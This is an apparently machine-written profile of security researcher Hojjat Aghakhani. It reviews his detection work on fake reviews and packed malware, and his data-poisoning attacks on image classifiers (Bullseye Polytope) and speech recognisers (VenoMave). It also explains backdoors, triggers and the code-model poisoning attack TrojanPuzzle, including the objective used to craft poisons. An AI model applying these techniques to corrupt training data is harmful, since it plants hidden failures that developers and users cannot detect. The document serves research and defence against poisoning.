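# Hojjat Aghakhani: career and research on poisoning machine learning

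## Who is Hojjat Aghakhani, and what is his career?

Hojjat Aghakhani is a computer scientist who works on the security of machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. His best-known papers are about data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from so that the model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. He received his doctorate from the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) in 2023. Between 2021 and 2024, he was first author of three papers that tested poisoning attacks on image classifiers, speech recognition systems and language models that suggest code to programmers. His earlier work was mostly defensive, using machine learning to detect fake reviews and malicious software.

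### Education and research career

Aghakhani studied computer engineering at Sharif University of Technology in Iran from 2011 to 2016, earning a bachelor's degree. His first publication, from 2016, was about cancer, not security. With Negin Malekian and two others, he built a computer model of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early breast cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. They simulated cells as separate agents and used evolutionary game theory to examine how gap junctions, the channels between neighbouring cells, affect the cancer's progress.

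He began his doctorate at UCSB in 2016. Christopher Kruegel and Giovanni Vigna co-chaired his committee, and the third member was Yu-Xiang Wang, who co-wrote the first of his poisoning papers. The committee approved his dissertation, *Machine Learning and Security in Adversarial Settings* (Aghakhani, 2023), in May 2023. It collects the five papers on which he is first author, one per chapter.

The chapters follow the order of his work. He spent his first years at Santa Barbara on detection, with a system for spotting fake hotel reviews and a large study of malware classifiers. Part of the malware study tested an attack, in which small additions to a malicious program were meant to get it past a classifier. His first project on poisoning was Bullseye Polytope, an attack on image classifiers. VenoMave, an attack on speech recognition, came next, and TrojanPuzzle, an attack on code-suggestion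 models, was the last project of his doctorate.

Kruegel and Vigna lead UCSB's Computer Security Lab (SecLab), and Aghakhani's move from defence to attack fits its approach. The lab describes this approach as offensive, meaning that its researchers learn how a system breaks, then build tools that find and repair such weaknesses automatically. Its subjects include operating-system kernels, the firmware inside phones and other devices, web applications, blockchains and malware. The lab also founded Shellphish, a competitive hacking team. SecLab researchers use machine learning to analyse threats and also study the security of AI systems, and Aghakhani's dissertation devotes one half to each subject.

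Aghakhani did part of the TrojanPuzzle research as an intern at Microsoft Research, according to a footnote in *TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2024). The footnote gives no dates, but a preprint of the paper was out by January 2023, so at least the original work took place during his doctorate.

Kruegel and Vigna co-authored eleven of the twelve papers in his 2023 CV, all but the one on the cancer model. He also wrote repeatedly with fellow students in the lab, including Aravind Machiry (three papers) and Dongyu Meng (two). Stefano Ortolani, an industry researcher, worked with him on two malware papers in the CV and on a third after it. The outside groups he worked with on poisoning each joined him for a single project. TrojanPuzzle had ten authors, six of them at Microsoft and one, David Evans, at the University of Virginia. For VenoMave he worked with Lea Schönherr, Thorsten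 Eisenhofer, Dorothea Kolossa and Thorsten Holz, a German group with experience in speech security. That connection may have come through his advisers, since Kruegel's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him on Holz's doctoral committee at the University of Mannheim in 2009.

### Publications

The table covers the twelve papers in the CV, with dates corrected from later records.

| Year | Paper | Subject | Venue | Author position |
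|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Integrating Evolutionary Game Theory… | Model of early breast cancer | Computer Methods and Programs in Biomedicine | 4th of 4 |
| 2018 | Detecting Deceptive Reviews… | Fake reviews | IEEE Security and Privacy Workshops | 1st of 5 |
| 2019 | Towards Automatically Generating… | Test data for code-checking tools | Workshop on Binary Analysis Research | 4th of 6 |
| 2019 | Think Outside the Dataset | Fake reviews | The Web Conference | 2nd of 5 |
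| 2019 | Neurlux | Malware detection | Annual Computer Security Applications Conference | 3rd of 6 |
| 2020 | When Malware is Packin' Heat | Limits of malware classifiers | Network and Distributed System Security Symposium | 1st of 8 |
| 2021 | One Size Does Not Fit All | Brazilian financial malware | ACM Transactions on Privacy and Security | 2nd of 8 |
| 2021 | Bran | Finding code likely to be vulnerable | ACM Asia Conference on Computer and Communications Security | 4th of 8 |
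| 2021 | Bullseye Polytope | Poisoning image classifiers | IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy | 1st of 5 |
| 2022 | DeepCASE | Sorting security alerts | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 2nd of 10 |
| 2023 | VenoMave | Poisoning speech recognition | IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning | 1st of 7 |
| 2024 | TrojanPuzzle | Poisoning code-suggestion models | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 1st of 10 |

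The first author of a computer-security paper has usually done most of the work, while advisers tend to come last. Aghakhani's own account is consistent with this. He writes that he "helped" the lead authors on Neurlux, DeepCASE and the second fake-review paper, and names himself as corresponding author on two of those three. Kruegel counts four conferences as the top venues in his field. Three of the twelve papers appeared at these conferences, and Aghakhani led two of the three, the 2020 malware study and TrojanPuzzle.

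Some entries in the CV were out of date by the time the papers appeared. The CV lists TrojanPuzzle as under revision for the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, but UC Santa Barbara's publication list places it at the May 2024 meeting. The CV dates the study of Brazilian malware to 2020, but the journal issue is from January 2021. VenoMave's subtitle changed from "Clean-Label Poisoning" to "Targeted Poisoning Against Speech Recognition", and Schönherr moved ahead of Eisenhofer in the order of authors. SecLab's records wrongly place Bullseye Polytope at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2021. It appeared that September at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy, a separate conference.

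Aghakhani published one further paper after his doctorate, as second author to Vasan. *DEEPCAPA*, from December 2024, presents a system that works out what a piece of Windows malware can do once another tool has flagged it as malicious. The paper gives his affiliation as UCSB, but that may only reflect where he did the research. His present role is unconfirmed, as Kruegel lists him among the doctoral graduates of 2023 without giving later jobs for any of them. The only trace of a talk is in the bibliographic database entry *Hojjat Aghakhani*, which includes a lightning talk on fraudulent reviews at the 2019 Web Conference but doesn't name the speaker.

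### The basic ideas of data poisoning

A spam filter illustrates the terms used in this research well, because most people with an email account have helped train one. Whenever someone marks a message as junk, or moves one out of the junk folder, the mail provider gains an example, which is a text with a label. A large collection of these examples is *training data*. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The provider then uses the model to classify messages that nobody has labelled.

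Let *x* be a message, *y* its label and *θ* the parameters. Training searches for the *θ* that minimizes the total error over all pairs (*x*, *y*). Afterwards *θ* stays fixed, and the filter computes an answer for each new *x*.

A spammer can attack either stage. One option is to change a few words in the message until it passes the filter. The result is an *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly to fool a model that has already been trained. This attack changes *x* but not *θ*.

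The other option is *data poisoning*, in which the spammer gets his own examples into the provider's collection. Training on the corrupted pairs produces a different *θ*, so the error is built into the filter before the spammer sends anything. The message he later sends can be ordinary spam. Aghakhani stresses that because the input is unaltered when the filter fails, the evidence lies in the training data, which developers usually do not release with the model.

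In *clean-label poisoning*, the attacker alters training examples whose labels still look correct to a person, so a reviewer who reads them finds nothing wrong. Anyone who looked through the data would notice a cruder attack, such as a thousand obvious scams labelled "not spam". Clean-label poisoning is possible because a neural network compares inputs differently from a person. It converts each input into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a *feature space* where similar inputs lie close together. A harmless newsletter with slightly adjusted wording can still read like a newsletter but lie close, in feature space, to the scam that the spammer plans to send. If enough of these newsletters are labelled "not spam", the filter learns to classify that whole region as safe and lets the scam through.

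Poisoning attacks also differ in how much they try to change. Some target a single input, such as a photograph that the attacker wants the model to misread. A *backdoor* covers a whole class of inputs. The model misbehaves whenever the input contains a certain feature, the *trigger*, and works normally otherwise. For example, a backdoored spam filter might let through every message that contains some odd phrase. Its owner could test it on thousands of ordinary emails and see nothing wrong, since none of them would contain the phrase. A trigger can also be something ordinary, as in the code-suggestion study by Aghakhani and colleagues, where it is a common kind of programming task that the victim would do in normal work.

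Few organisations train a large model from scratch, because the computing and data cost too much. A company that wanted its own spam filter would more likely take a language model that someone else had trained on general text and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller or more specialised dataset, in this case the company's own labelled mail. *Transfer learning* is the broader practice of reusing a model trained on one task as the starting point for another. Linear transfer learning needs the least computing. The original network stays frozen and only turns inputs into points in feature space, and the company trains a simple classifier on those points. In end-to-end transfer learning, training continues to change the whole network. Aghakhani's own work includes an example of transfer learning, the malware system by Vasan and colleagues. Its network first learned to fill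 in missing steps in unlabelled sequences of the requests that programs make to Windows, and then learned from labelled malware which sequences go with which malicious behaviour.

This kind of reuse can help an attacker who knows which network the victim starts from, because he can work out in advance where his altered examples will land in feature space. Otherwise, he has to guess using other networks, and an attack tuned to one network may fail on another. Bullseye Polytope is largely an attempt to solve this problem. Speech-recognition systems are harder to poison because developers generally train them from scratch, so the attacker has no existing network to study.

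Aghakhani argues that attackers can realistically get examples into training data because developers collect it from the internet and other sources they do not control, and vetting it carefully is expensive, if not impossible. Code-suggestion models are a clear example, since their developers use public repositories that anyone can contribute to. He considers federated learning even more exposed, because the training data stays on users' devices and the developer receives only the resulting changes to the model, so the developer cannot inspect the examples even in principle. He also cites a survey of 28 industry organisations that ranked poisoning as the most severe threat to their machine-learning systems. The sample is small and the survey measured concern rather than actual attacks, but it does show that practitioners took the danger seriously while he was working on it.

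Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as its *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. If a spammer sends 100 messages containing the trigger phrase and 40 reach the inbox, the rate is 40%. The definition of a test case varies from paper to paper. In the speech study, it is an attempt to make the system recognize a chosen word instead of the one spoken. In the code study, it is an unfinished program for which the model suggests several completions, any of which may be insecure. Because of this difference, a rate of 40% in one paper and 80% in the other would not mean that the second attack was twice as strong.

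## What did he find about using machine learning to catch fraud and malware?

Aghakhani's two early projects on detection covered fake hotel reviews and malware. The malware project is more important because it showed that a classifier can score well using clues that have little to do with what a program does.

### Fake hotel reviews

Labelled examples of fake reviews are much scarcer than labelled spam. Most people can recognise a spam email, but a good fake review reads like a real one, and often only its writer knows it is fake. One early research group treated duplicate reviews as fake. Another had tourism students write reviews, which produced 42 fakes and 40 genuine ones. In *Detecting Deceptive Reviews using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), Aghakhani, Machiry and colleagues described the largest labelled collection they knew of, which had 800 positive reviews of 20 Chicago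 hotels. Established TripAdvisor users wrote 400 of them, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, wrote the 400 fakes.

Their system, FakeGAN, adds generated fakes to this collection. It adapts the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two neural networks train against each other. A generator produces imitations, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real data. People usually build GANs for the generator, for instance to make realistic images, but FakeGAN's purpose is to train a good discriminator, which then serves as the detector.

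FakeGAN has one generator and two discriminators. The first discriminator, *D*, separates truthful reviews from fakes, whether a person or the generator wrote them. The second, *D′*, separates human-written fakes from the generator's. The generator's reward for a review *S* is

*D*(*S*) + *D′*(*S*),

where *D*(*S*) is the estimated probability that the review is truthful and *D′*(*S*) the estimated probability that it is a human-written fake. To score well on both, a review has to resemble the work of a human fraudster and also pass as genuine. One difficulty is that the generator writes one word at a time, while the discriminators can only judge whole reviews. FakeGAN therefore finishes each partial review in 16 different ways and uses the average reward to judge the latest word. The discriminators then train on the new fakes, and the cycle repeats.

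FakeGAN classified 89.1% of reviews correctly, nearly as many as the best supervised method (one that learns only from labelled examples), which scored about 89.8% on the same data. Training against the generator raised the accuracy of *D* from about 82% to 89%. The second discriminator also helped, since a version with only *D* reached 84% at best. The system was hard to tune, and accuracy hovered around 77% when the generator and the discriminators trained equally often.

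Aghakhani and colleagues present FakeGAN as a way around the shortage of labels, but their experiment doesn't test this. Apart from the generator's output, FakeGAN learned from labelled reviews, as the supervised method did, and they never measured how it would perform with fewer of them. All the fake reviews came from paid workers and all the genuine ones from established users, so the detector, *D*, may partly have learned to tell those two groups apart. A hotel owner praising his own hotel might write quite differently from a paid worker.

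### Packed programs and malware classifiers

Aghakhani's next project, on *packing*, addresses the same doubt. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine that restores it when someone runs it. The packed program behaves like the original, but until it runs, most of its contents look like noise. Malware authors use packers to hide their code from antivirus software, and honest developers use them to protect their intellectual property and prevent licence abuse. Among the files that one security company collected from its customers over about three years, around 75% of the malware was packed and, at the peak, so was 50% of the benign (harmless) software.

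Packing is a particular problem for static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Antivirus companies like static analysis because running every suspicious file in an isolated environment takes a lot of computing power, and some malware behaves innocently when it detects such an environment. Many researchers assumed packing would defeat classifiers based on static analysis. When these classifiers did well anyway, many experts suspected they were only detecting the packing.

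An invented example shows why that would matter. Suppose a company tests a detector on 100 malicious programs, all packed, and 100 benign ones, of which only two are packed. A detector that calls every packed program malicious gets 198 of the 200 right, an accuracy of 99%. The company then installs it on a network with 1,000 programs. Ten are malicious and packed, and half of the 990 benign ones are also packed. The detector raises 505 alarms, of which 495 are false. It would also miss any unpacked malware.

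In *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (2020), Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues asked whether static analysis of packed programs gives a classifier enough information to recognise malware. Of 30 earlier papers they reviewed on static malware detection with machine learning, ten didn't mention packing and another ten covered only unpacked programs.

Aghakhani and his co-authors built two datasets. The "wild" dataset has 50,724 Windows programs that were in circulation in 2017: 33,681 packed malicious, 12,647 packed benign and 4,396 unpacked benign. To make the "lab" dataset, they ran these programs through nine existing packers and one of their own, which produced 341,444 more files. They therefore knew which packer had produced each lab file, which they often couldn't establish for the wild programs. They described each program by 56,543 features, such as the system functions it calls, the sizes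 of its parts and short sequences of bytes. Their main classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, but other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

In one experiment, a classifier trained on unpacked benign programs and packed malware made few mistakes on new files of the same kinds, but wrongly flagged 23.4% of packed benign programs as malware. In another, Aghakhani and his colleagues used four packers for the benign training files and five others for the malware, then swapped the two groups of packers for the test. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, far worse than random guessing, because the classifier was recognising the packer rather than the program inside.

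The classifier did much better when its training data included packed benign programs. Aghakhani and colleagues spread the packers evenly over benign and malicious programs and gradually raised the share of benign training files that were packed. With no packed benign files in training, the classifier wrongly flagged 99.76% of the packed benign files in the test. When all the benign training files were packed, that figure dropped to 16.03%, and the classifier missed 11.16% of the malware. Packing therefore did not make static classifiers useless, and their good scores came from more than detecting packing.

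The classifier relied on traces that packers leave behind. Many packers keep the Rich Header, a record of the tools that built the original program. For files packed with a commercial packer called Themida, this header alone was enough for 89% accuracy. Headers from a common type of compressed archive also often survived, and they were more frequent in benign programs. These traces carry some information about a program's origin, but not its behaviour. The meaning of some traces also depended on the packer. Malware had more "initialised data" (values stored in the file in advance) than benign software when packed with five of the packers, but less with three others.

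### Where the classifiers failed

Clues like these stop working when a packer removes or changes them. The table gives some of the results. False positives are the share of benign programs wrongly flagged, and false negatives are the share of malware missed.

| Training files | Test files | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed with Petite | Packed with Petite | 3.54% | 3.17% |
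| Packed with the eight other packers | Packed with Petite | 5.16% | 4.47% |
| Packed with kkrunchy | Packed with kkrunchy | 9.38% | 6.93% |
| Packed with the eight other packers | Packed with kkrunchy | 83.06% | 2.50% |
| Lab dataset | Packed files in the wild dataset | 7.27% | about 42% |

A classifier trained without files packed by Petite still performed well on them, and results were similarly tolerable for six of the nine packers. For the other three, kkrunchy, PECompact and tElock, the false-positive rates were 83%, 47% and 44%. The classifier had learned to use version information stored in the files, which most packers keep but kkrunchy removes. The last row matters most in practice because malware authors often write their own packers. A classifier trained on nine well-known packers missed about 42% of the packed malware in circulation.

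A classifier trained on the wild dataset also did badly on the lab files, wrongly flagging between 43% and 100% of the benign ones, depending on the packer. Giving it less information sometimes helped. When it used only the Rich Header, its false positive rate on Petite files fell from about 75% to 8%. The full classifier had the same header, but gave more weight to features that happened to work better in its training data.

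Aghakhani and colleagues wrote a packer that encrypts the whole program, to see what would happen if packing left no useful traces. The classifier still reached 72.67% accuracy, though they had expected it to fail completely. It used only the file's size and its entropy, a measure of how random its contents look. The benign programs in their collection happened to be larger, which encryption didn't hide. When they removed these two features and chose the remaining ones from balanced data, accuracy dropped to 50%, no better than guessing. The classifiers were also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

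Commercial products had similar trouble. In February 2019 the team submitted packed programs to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, and looked at six engines that use machine learning and only static analysis. For each packer, they sent 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious files. The six engines flagged between about 67% and 92% of the benign files, and flagged malicious files at almost the same rates. One engine, for example, flagged 79% of the benign programs packed with Themida and 78% of the malicious ones, so its verdict was almost useless for telling them apart. In a separate test, the team packed 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10 with Themida, and more than ten antivirus tools flagged 564 of them.

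The problem can spread, because many researchers take their labels from VirusTotal. If its engines label a packed benign program as malicious, the mistake enters the next training set even if nobody tampers with the data. Aghakhani and colleagues recommended combining static analysis with dynamic analysis, which observes a program as it runs, though they admitted that malware can also evade dynamic analysis.

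The study has some limits. All the malware in it was packed, because the team discarded any malicious files in which they found no packing. They covered only one kind of Windows program and didn't examine how classifiers age as malware changes. The commercial results are from 2019, so they can't show how today's products perform.

### Later research on static classifiers

Later work supports the main finding. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) trained new classifiers on six mixtures of the wild dataset. Half of each mixture was packed malware, and the benign half ranged from entirely unpacked to entirely packed. They used TRUSTEE to approximate each classifier with a simple decision tree, then inspected the most important features by hand. By their count, 85–90% of these features were unrelated to malicious behaviour.

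When all the benign programs were unpacked, the classifier relied mostly on a byte pattern left by a common compiler, which packing hides. As packed benign programs replaced the unpacked ones, it switched to traces of digital signatures, which were common in benign files and rare in malware. Balancing the data for packing had therefore replaced one shortcut with another. A signature is a reasonable clue because it can identify a program's publisher, but the 2020 study had already pointed out that malware such as Stuxnet carried valid signatures.

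Mohammed and Zhang found similar results with a second type of classifier. They also used EMBER, a public malware dataset, where a single feature usually dominated each classifier's decisions. The EMBER result is weaker confirmation than it seems, because part of the wild dataset that Aghakhani and his co-authors used came from EMBER.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Davide Balzarotti, a co-author of the packing study, later worked with Vitale, Caballero and colleagues on a broader comparison of malware classifiers. They observed that many studies reported almost perfect scores but assembled their data differently, so it was unclear how much the scores depended on the data. *Automated Malware Family Classification using Weighted Hierarchical Ensembles of Large Language Models* (2026) also cites earlier research, rather than a new test, for its claim that static classifiers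 are often much less accurate on real malware that keeps changing its form.

### Other detection systems he worked on

By his own account, Aghakhani also helped Shirin Nilizadeh with OneReview and Chani Jindal with Neurlux. OneReview compares a business's reputation on several review sites and looks for sudden changes that appear on only some of them. Neurlux runs a suspicious program and processes the resulting report of its behaviour much as a text classifier processes a document, so nobody has to choose the features by hand.

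The third system, DeepCASE, on which he helped Thijs van Ede, is for security analysts who receive more alerts than they can investigate. It looks at each alert together with up to ten earlier ones from the same device and groups similar sequences, so an analyst can check a few from each group instead of every alert. Aghakhani reports that it cut analysts' workload by 95.39%, but *DEEPCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure of 90.53%, based on five months of data from 20 organisations. Simply merging repeated alerts over a day would have cut the workload by almost as much, 87.83%, but that method underestimated the risk of 1.34% of the events it covered, compared with fewer than 0.001% for DeepCASE.

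## How did he show that image and speech models can be poisoned?

In his dissertation, Aghakhani calls poisoning an overlooked threat. His main evidence is the survey of 28 organisations mentioned earlier. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft asked each organisation which single attack would hurt it most. Ten named poisoning and six named model stealing, the next most common answer, in which an outsider reconstructs a proprietary model. Few were preparing for either attack. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem, and one security analyst said such attacks looked "futuristic". The survey therefore supports "overlooked" better than his claim that practitioners see poisoning as the most severe threat, since ten is well short of half. A later survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), found that some poisoning had already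 occurred in practice.

Aghakhani also argues that a faster attack lets defenders try more ideas. Researchers who design a defence have to test it against many poisoned datasets. In 2020 the leading attack on transfer learning needed about 17 hours on a graphics processor to make five poisoned images for one target. At that rate, a test with 50 targets would take one processor about five weeks. Aghakhani released his poisoned images and his code, which attackers can also use.

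### Bullseye Polytope

In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) imagined a developer who fine-tunes a network that already recognises objects, using 500 small photographs, 50 for each of ten classes such as frogs and ships. The attacker wants the finished model to label one particular photograph of a frog as a ship. He can slightly alter five of the ship photographs, which keep their correct labels, but he doesn't alter the frog photograph. He can't see inside the developer's network, and in the harder tests he doesn't even know its architecture, or general design. He knows which images it was originally trained on, so he trains substitute networks on them and hopes that poisoned photographs that work on the substitutes will also work on the developer's network.

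The attack grew out of two earlier ones. The first, Feature Collision (2018), alters a photograph of a ship until its features almost match those of the frog. A classifier trained to label the altered photograph a ship will then tend to label the frog a ship too. This works when the attacker knows the developer's network, but images with nearly the same features in one network may have very different features in another. The attacker can force a match in many substitute networks at once, but this leaves visible traces. When Zhu, Huang and colleagues tried it with a fish as the target in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), the fish's tail showed in a poisoned photograph of a hook. They proposed the second attack, Convex Polytope, which surrounds the target in feature space with several poisons so that none of them has to match it.

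A two-dimensional example shows why surrounding the target works, although real feature spaces have far more dimensions. Suppose three poisoned ship photographs lie at (0, 2), (−2, −1) and (2, −1), and the target frog photograph lies at the centre of the triangle they form, (0, 0). A linear classifier scores each point by adding a constant to a weighted sum of its coordinates, and labels it a ship if the score is above zero. If the score is *y* + 1.2, the poisons score 3.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so all three are classified as ships. The target is the average of the three points, so its score is the average of their scores, 1.2, and the classifier labels it a ship too.

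The same holds anywhere inside the triangle, because every point there is a weighted average of the corners, and a weighted average of positive scores is positive. With ten classes, the argument applies to the ship score minus the score of each other class. Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the target lies outside the triangle, some linear classifier will label all the poisons as ships and the target as something else.

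Convex Polytope's weakness is that it can stop as soon as the target reaches the edge of the triangle. Suppose the target ends up at (0, −1), halfway between the two lower poisons. The attack succeeds in the substitute network, but the developer's network will place the images slightly differently. If it shifts the target down by 0.3 relative to the poisons, the target lands outside the triangle at (0, −1.3), where the classifier above scores it −0.1 and correctly labels it a frog. The same shift would move a target at the centre to (0, −0.3), which is still inside the triangle and scores 0.9.

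Bullseye Polytope therefore aims for the centre. It chooses the poisoned images *p*₁ to *p*ₖ that minimise

(1/2*m*) Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(*t*) − (1/*k*) Σⱼ φᵢ(*p*ⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(*t*)‖²,

while keeping |*p*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ| ≤ ε for every colour value in every image.

Here *t* is the target image, and φᵢ(*t*) is its feature vector, the list of features that the *i*-th of *m* substitute networks computes for it. The attacker makes *k* poisons, each *p*ⱼ from an original photograph *b*ⱼ. The double bars denote a vector's length, and the top of the fraction is the squared distance between the target's feature vector and the average of the poisons' feature vectors. Dividing by the squared length of the target's feature vector stops networks with large feature values from dominating the sum. The limit on visible change, ε, was a tenth of the full colour range in the main experiments.

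Without that division, the squared distance in the example is 0 for the central target and 1 for the one on the edge. Convex Polytope gives both a distance of 0, because it uses whatever weights fit best in each network instead of equal weights of 1/*k*. Searching for those weights took about 15 of its 17 hours, so using equal weights also made the attack much faster.

### How much better was it?

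Aghakhani and colleagues report their gains over Convex Polytope as percentages, but the figures are differences in percentage points. For example, they call 57.75% against 51.25% a 6.5% improvement. Their attack's success rate was 7.44 points higher in linear transfer learning, where the network stays frozen, and 26.75 points higher in end-to-end transfer learning, where it is trained further. Both gains come from a slower variant that averages the poisons' features over three passes, with random parts of the network switched off. The plain version gained 18.25 points in the end-to-end tests.

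The speed gap was largest with ten poisons, where the plain version took 7 minutes and Convex Polytope took 603. The slower variant was still about 12 times as fast as Convex Polytope in the end-to-end tests.

To check that centring the target was responsible, they tried nine sets of fixed but unequal weights. Success generally rose as the weights became more even. Most failures occurred because clean frog photographs lay so close to the target that the model still classified it as a frog. Sometimes the model also classified a few of the poisons as frogs, which breaks the condition the triangle argument depends on. Success also depended heavily on the attacker's knowledge. When the substitutes had been trained on entirely different images from the developer's network, both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time, and centring hardly helped.

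A real object rarely looks the same in two photographs, so the team also aimed the attack at the average features of five views of a car. In linear transfer learning, the model then misclassified 49.56% of the views that the attacker hadn't used, over 16 percentage points more than with a single view. Using five views required no extra poisons.

### Independent tests and a defence

Most earlier comparisons between poisoning attacks were unreliable because each team used its own networks, dataset sizes and target images. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues found that randomly flipping and cropping the training images, a common practice, cut Feature Collision's success rate from 92% to 51% and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 19%. They then tested six attacks under the same conditions on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The table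 compares Bullseye Polytope with the best of the other attacks in each test.

| Test | Bullseye Polytope | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, transfer learning, known network | 85.0% | 33.0% (Convex Polytope) |
| CIFAR-10, transfer learning, unknown network | 8.5% | 9.5% (Hidden Trigger Backdoor) |
| CIFAR-10, training from scratch | 2.33% | 26.0% (Witches' Brew) |
| Tiny ImageNet, transfer learning, known network | 100.0% | 49.0% (Feature Collision) |
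| Tiny ImageNet, transfer learning, unknown network | 10.5% | 2.0% (Feature Collision) |
| Tiny ImageNet, training from scratch | 44.0% | 32.0% (Witches' Brew) |

Bullseye Polytope came first in four of the six tests, though Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that the attacks are "not easily ranked". In transfer learning, a backdoor attack was one point ahead on CIFAR-10 when the network was unknown, so Aghakhani and colleagues were not quite right to write that Bullseye Polytope beat all the others. The lead in the last row is small, with 11 successes against 8 in 25 trials (44% against 32%).

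More importantly, success fell far when the attacker didn't know the network. In the benchmark, the attacker had one substitute network, whereas Aghakhani and colleagues had used 18 in their linear tests and 12 in their end-to-end ones. The benchmark also allowed less visible change, with ε at about 0.03. Aghakhani and colleagues admit that their usual setting adds noticeable noise to the poisoned photographs. In their own tests, lowering ε to 0.03 reduced the success rate from 42.5% to 33%.

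A developer can also look for the poisons before training. In feature space, a poisoned ship photograph lies among frog photographs. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proposed finding the *k* nearest neighbours of every training image and discarding the image if its label is not the most common one among them. Their method removed 799 of 800 Feature Collision poisons, along with 0.6% of the clean images.

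Bullseye Polytope resisted mild versions of this defence better than Convex Polytope did. With five poisons and *k* set to 1, its success rate fell from 42.5% to 20.5%, while Convex Polytope's fell from 37.25% to 6.75%. Setting *k* to 10 stopped Bullseye Polytope completely, but it removed about 26 of the developer's 500 images, about 21 of them clean. Aghakhani and colleagues considered this too imprecise, although a developer with good reason to fear an attack may accept losing around 4% of the clean data.

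The defence has a more serious weakness when the poisons outnumber the clean images of the target's class, since the poisons can then form the majority among their neighbours. It is also less effective when the target belongs to none of the model's classes. With 25 poisons and a photograph of a flower as the target, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time at *k* = 50, a setting that fully protected an ordinary target. All these tests assumed that the attacker didn't know about the defence or try to evade it.

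### VenoMave

Aghakhani's next project, VenoMave, applied the same idea to speech recognition. Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) explain in *VenoMave* that methods for poisoning image models don't carry over directly. An image classifier gives one answer per picture, but a speech recogniser turns sound into a sequence of words, so causing a single wrong decision is not enough. Speech recognisers are also usually trained from scratch, which makes poisoning harder because the feature space keeps changing during training.

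The team attacked a hybrid recogniser, a design that Amazon's Alexa also used. A neural network, the acoustic model, takes the sound in short overlapping slices and estimates which part of a word each slice belongs to. A hidden Markov model, which contains the pronunciations and the grammar, then finds the most probable sequence of words. To turn "eight" into "nine", the attacker has to make the network misread a whole run of slices, in an order that the Markov model will decode as "nine".

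VenoMave treats each slice as a separate poisoning problem and applies the centring objective from Bullseye Polytope. It chooses a typical sequence of sounds for the new word from the training data. When Aghakhani's team chose the sequence at random instead, the success rate fell from 83.3% to 60%. To work against recognisers trained from scratch, VenoMave repeatedly trains new substitute recognisers on the poisoned data and readjusts the poisons.

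The main test used recordings of spoken digits. In each of 30 trials, the attacker tried to make the recogniser hear a different digit in one chosen recording, which he left unaltered. He succeeded in 25 or 26 of them, even though the victim's network had a different architecture and training settings from his own. The poisoned sound lasted about 25 seconds on average, or 0.17% of the training data. That percentage understates the tampering, because the attack spread those seconds over about 388 of the 8,623 recordings, or 4.5%. The poisoned recognisers still got about 98% or more of the words in ordinary test recordings right.

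On Speech Commands, a larger collection with 35 different words, the attack worked in 11 of 15 trials (73.3%) with 0.14% of the data poisoned. Aghakhani then used the poisons from those 11 trials to train an end-to-end recogniser, in which one network does the whole job. Four of the 11 attacks still worked, a transfer rate of 36.4%. He didn't test the poisons from the four failed trials, so the rate for a fresh attack could well be lower.

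The attack still had a success rate of 73.3% for digits and 33.3% for Speech Commands when the team played the chosen recordings through a loudspeaker in a real room. They also asked 23 English speakers to transcribe the poisoned recordings, and 87.1% of the transcriptions matched the original label. This supports the claim that the labels remained correct, but the listeners did not judge whether the recordings sounded suspicious.

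The main limits are the small vocabularies (11 words in one collection and 35 in the other) and the short targets. Success fell to 75% when the attacker tried to replace two digits and to 60% for three or four. Each attack also targeted a single recording, so it would not make the recogniser mishear everyone who says "eight". Aghakhani acknowledges the limited vocabulary and leaves larger datasets to future work.

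### What has changed since

Researchers still use Bullseye Polytope to test new defences. The defence in *SAGE* (2026) starts from a few training examples already verified as clean or poisoned and judges the rest by their similarity to these in feature space. On CIFAR-10, it limited Bullseye Polytope, Feature Collision and Gradient Matching (the method behind Witches' Brew) to a success rate of at most 5%. It also discards much less data than some earlier defences. Against Gradient Matching, it removed fewer than 900 images on average, while the defence EPIC removed more than 19,000.

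SAGE was less effective on Tiny ImageNet, where it cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 30% to 10% but found only 126 of the 250 poisons. A developer who only suspects an attack may also have no confirmed poisons to start from.

Many defences work only against certain kinds of poison. *ECLIPSE* (2024), which deals with attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, points out that converting images to grey removes some kinds of poison and not others. It also argues that researchers should measure how much a defence lowers accuracy when the data isn't poisoned, which is close to Aghakhani's complaint about Deep k-NN. Another approach is to try to prove mathematically that poisoning up to a certain strength cannot change a model's answer, whatever the attack. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), which cites Bullseye Polytope, takes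 this approach to backdoors.

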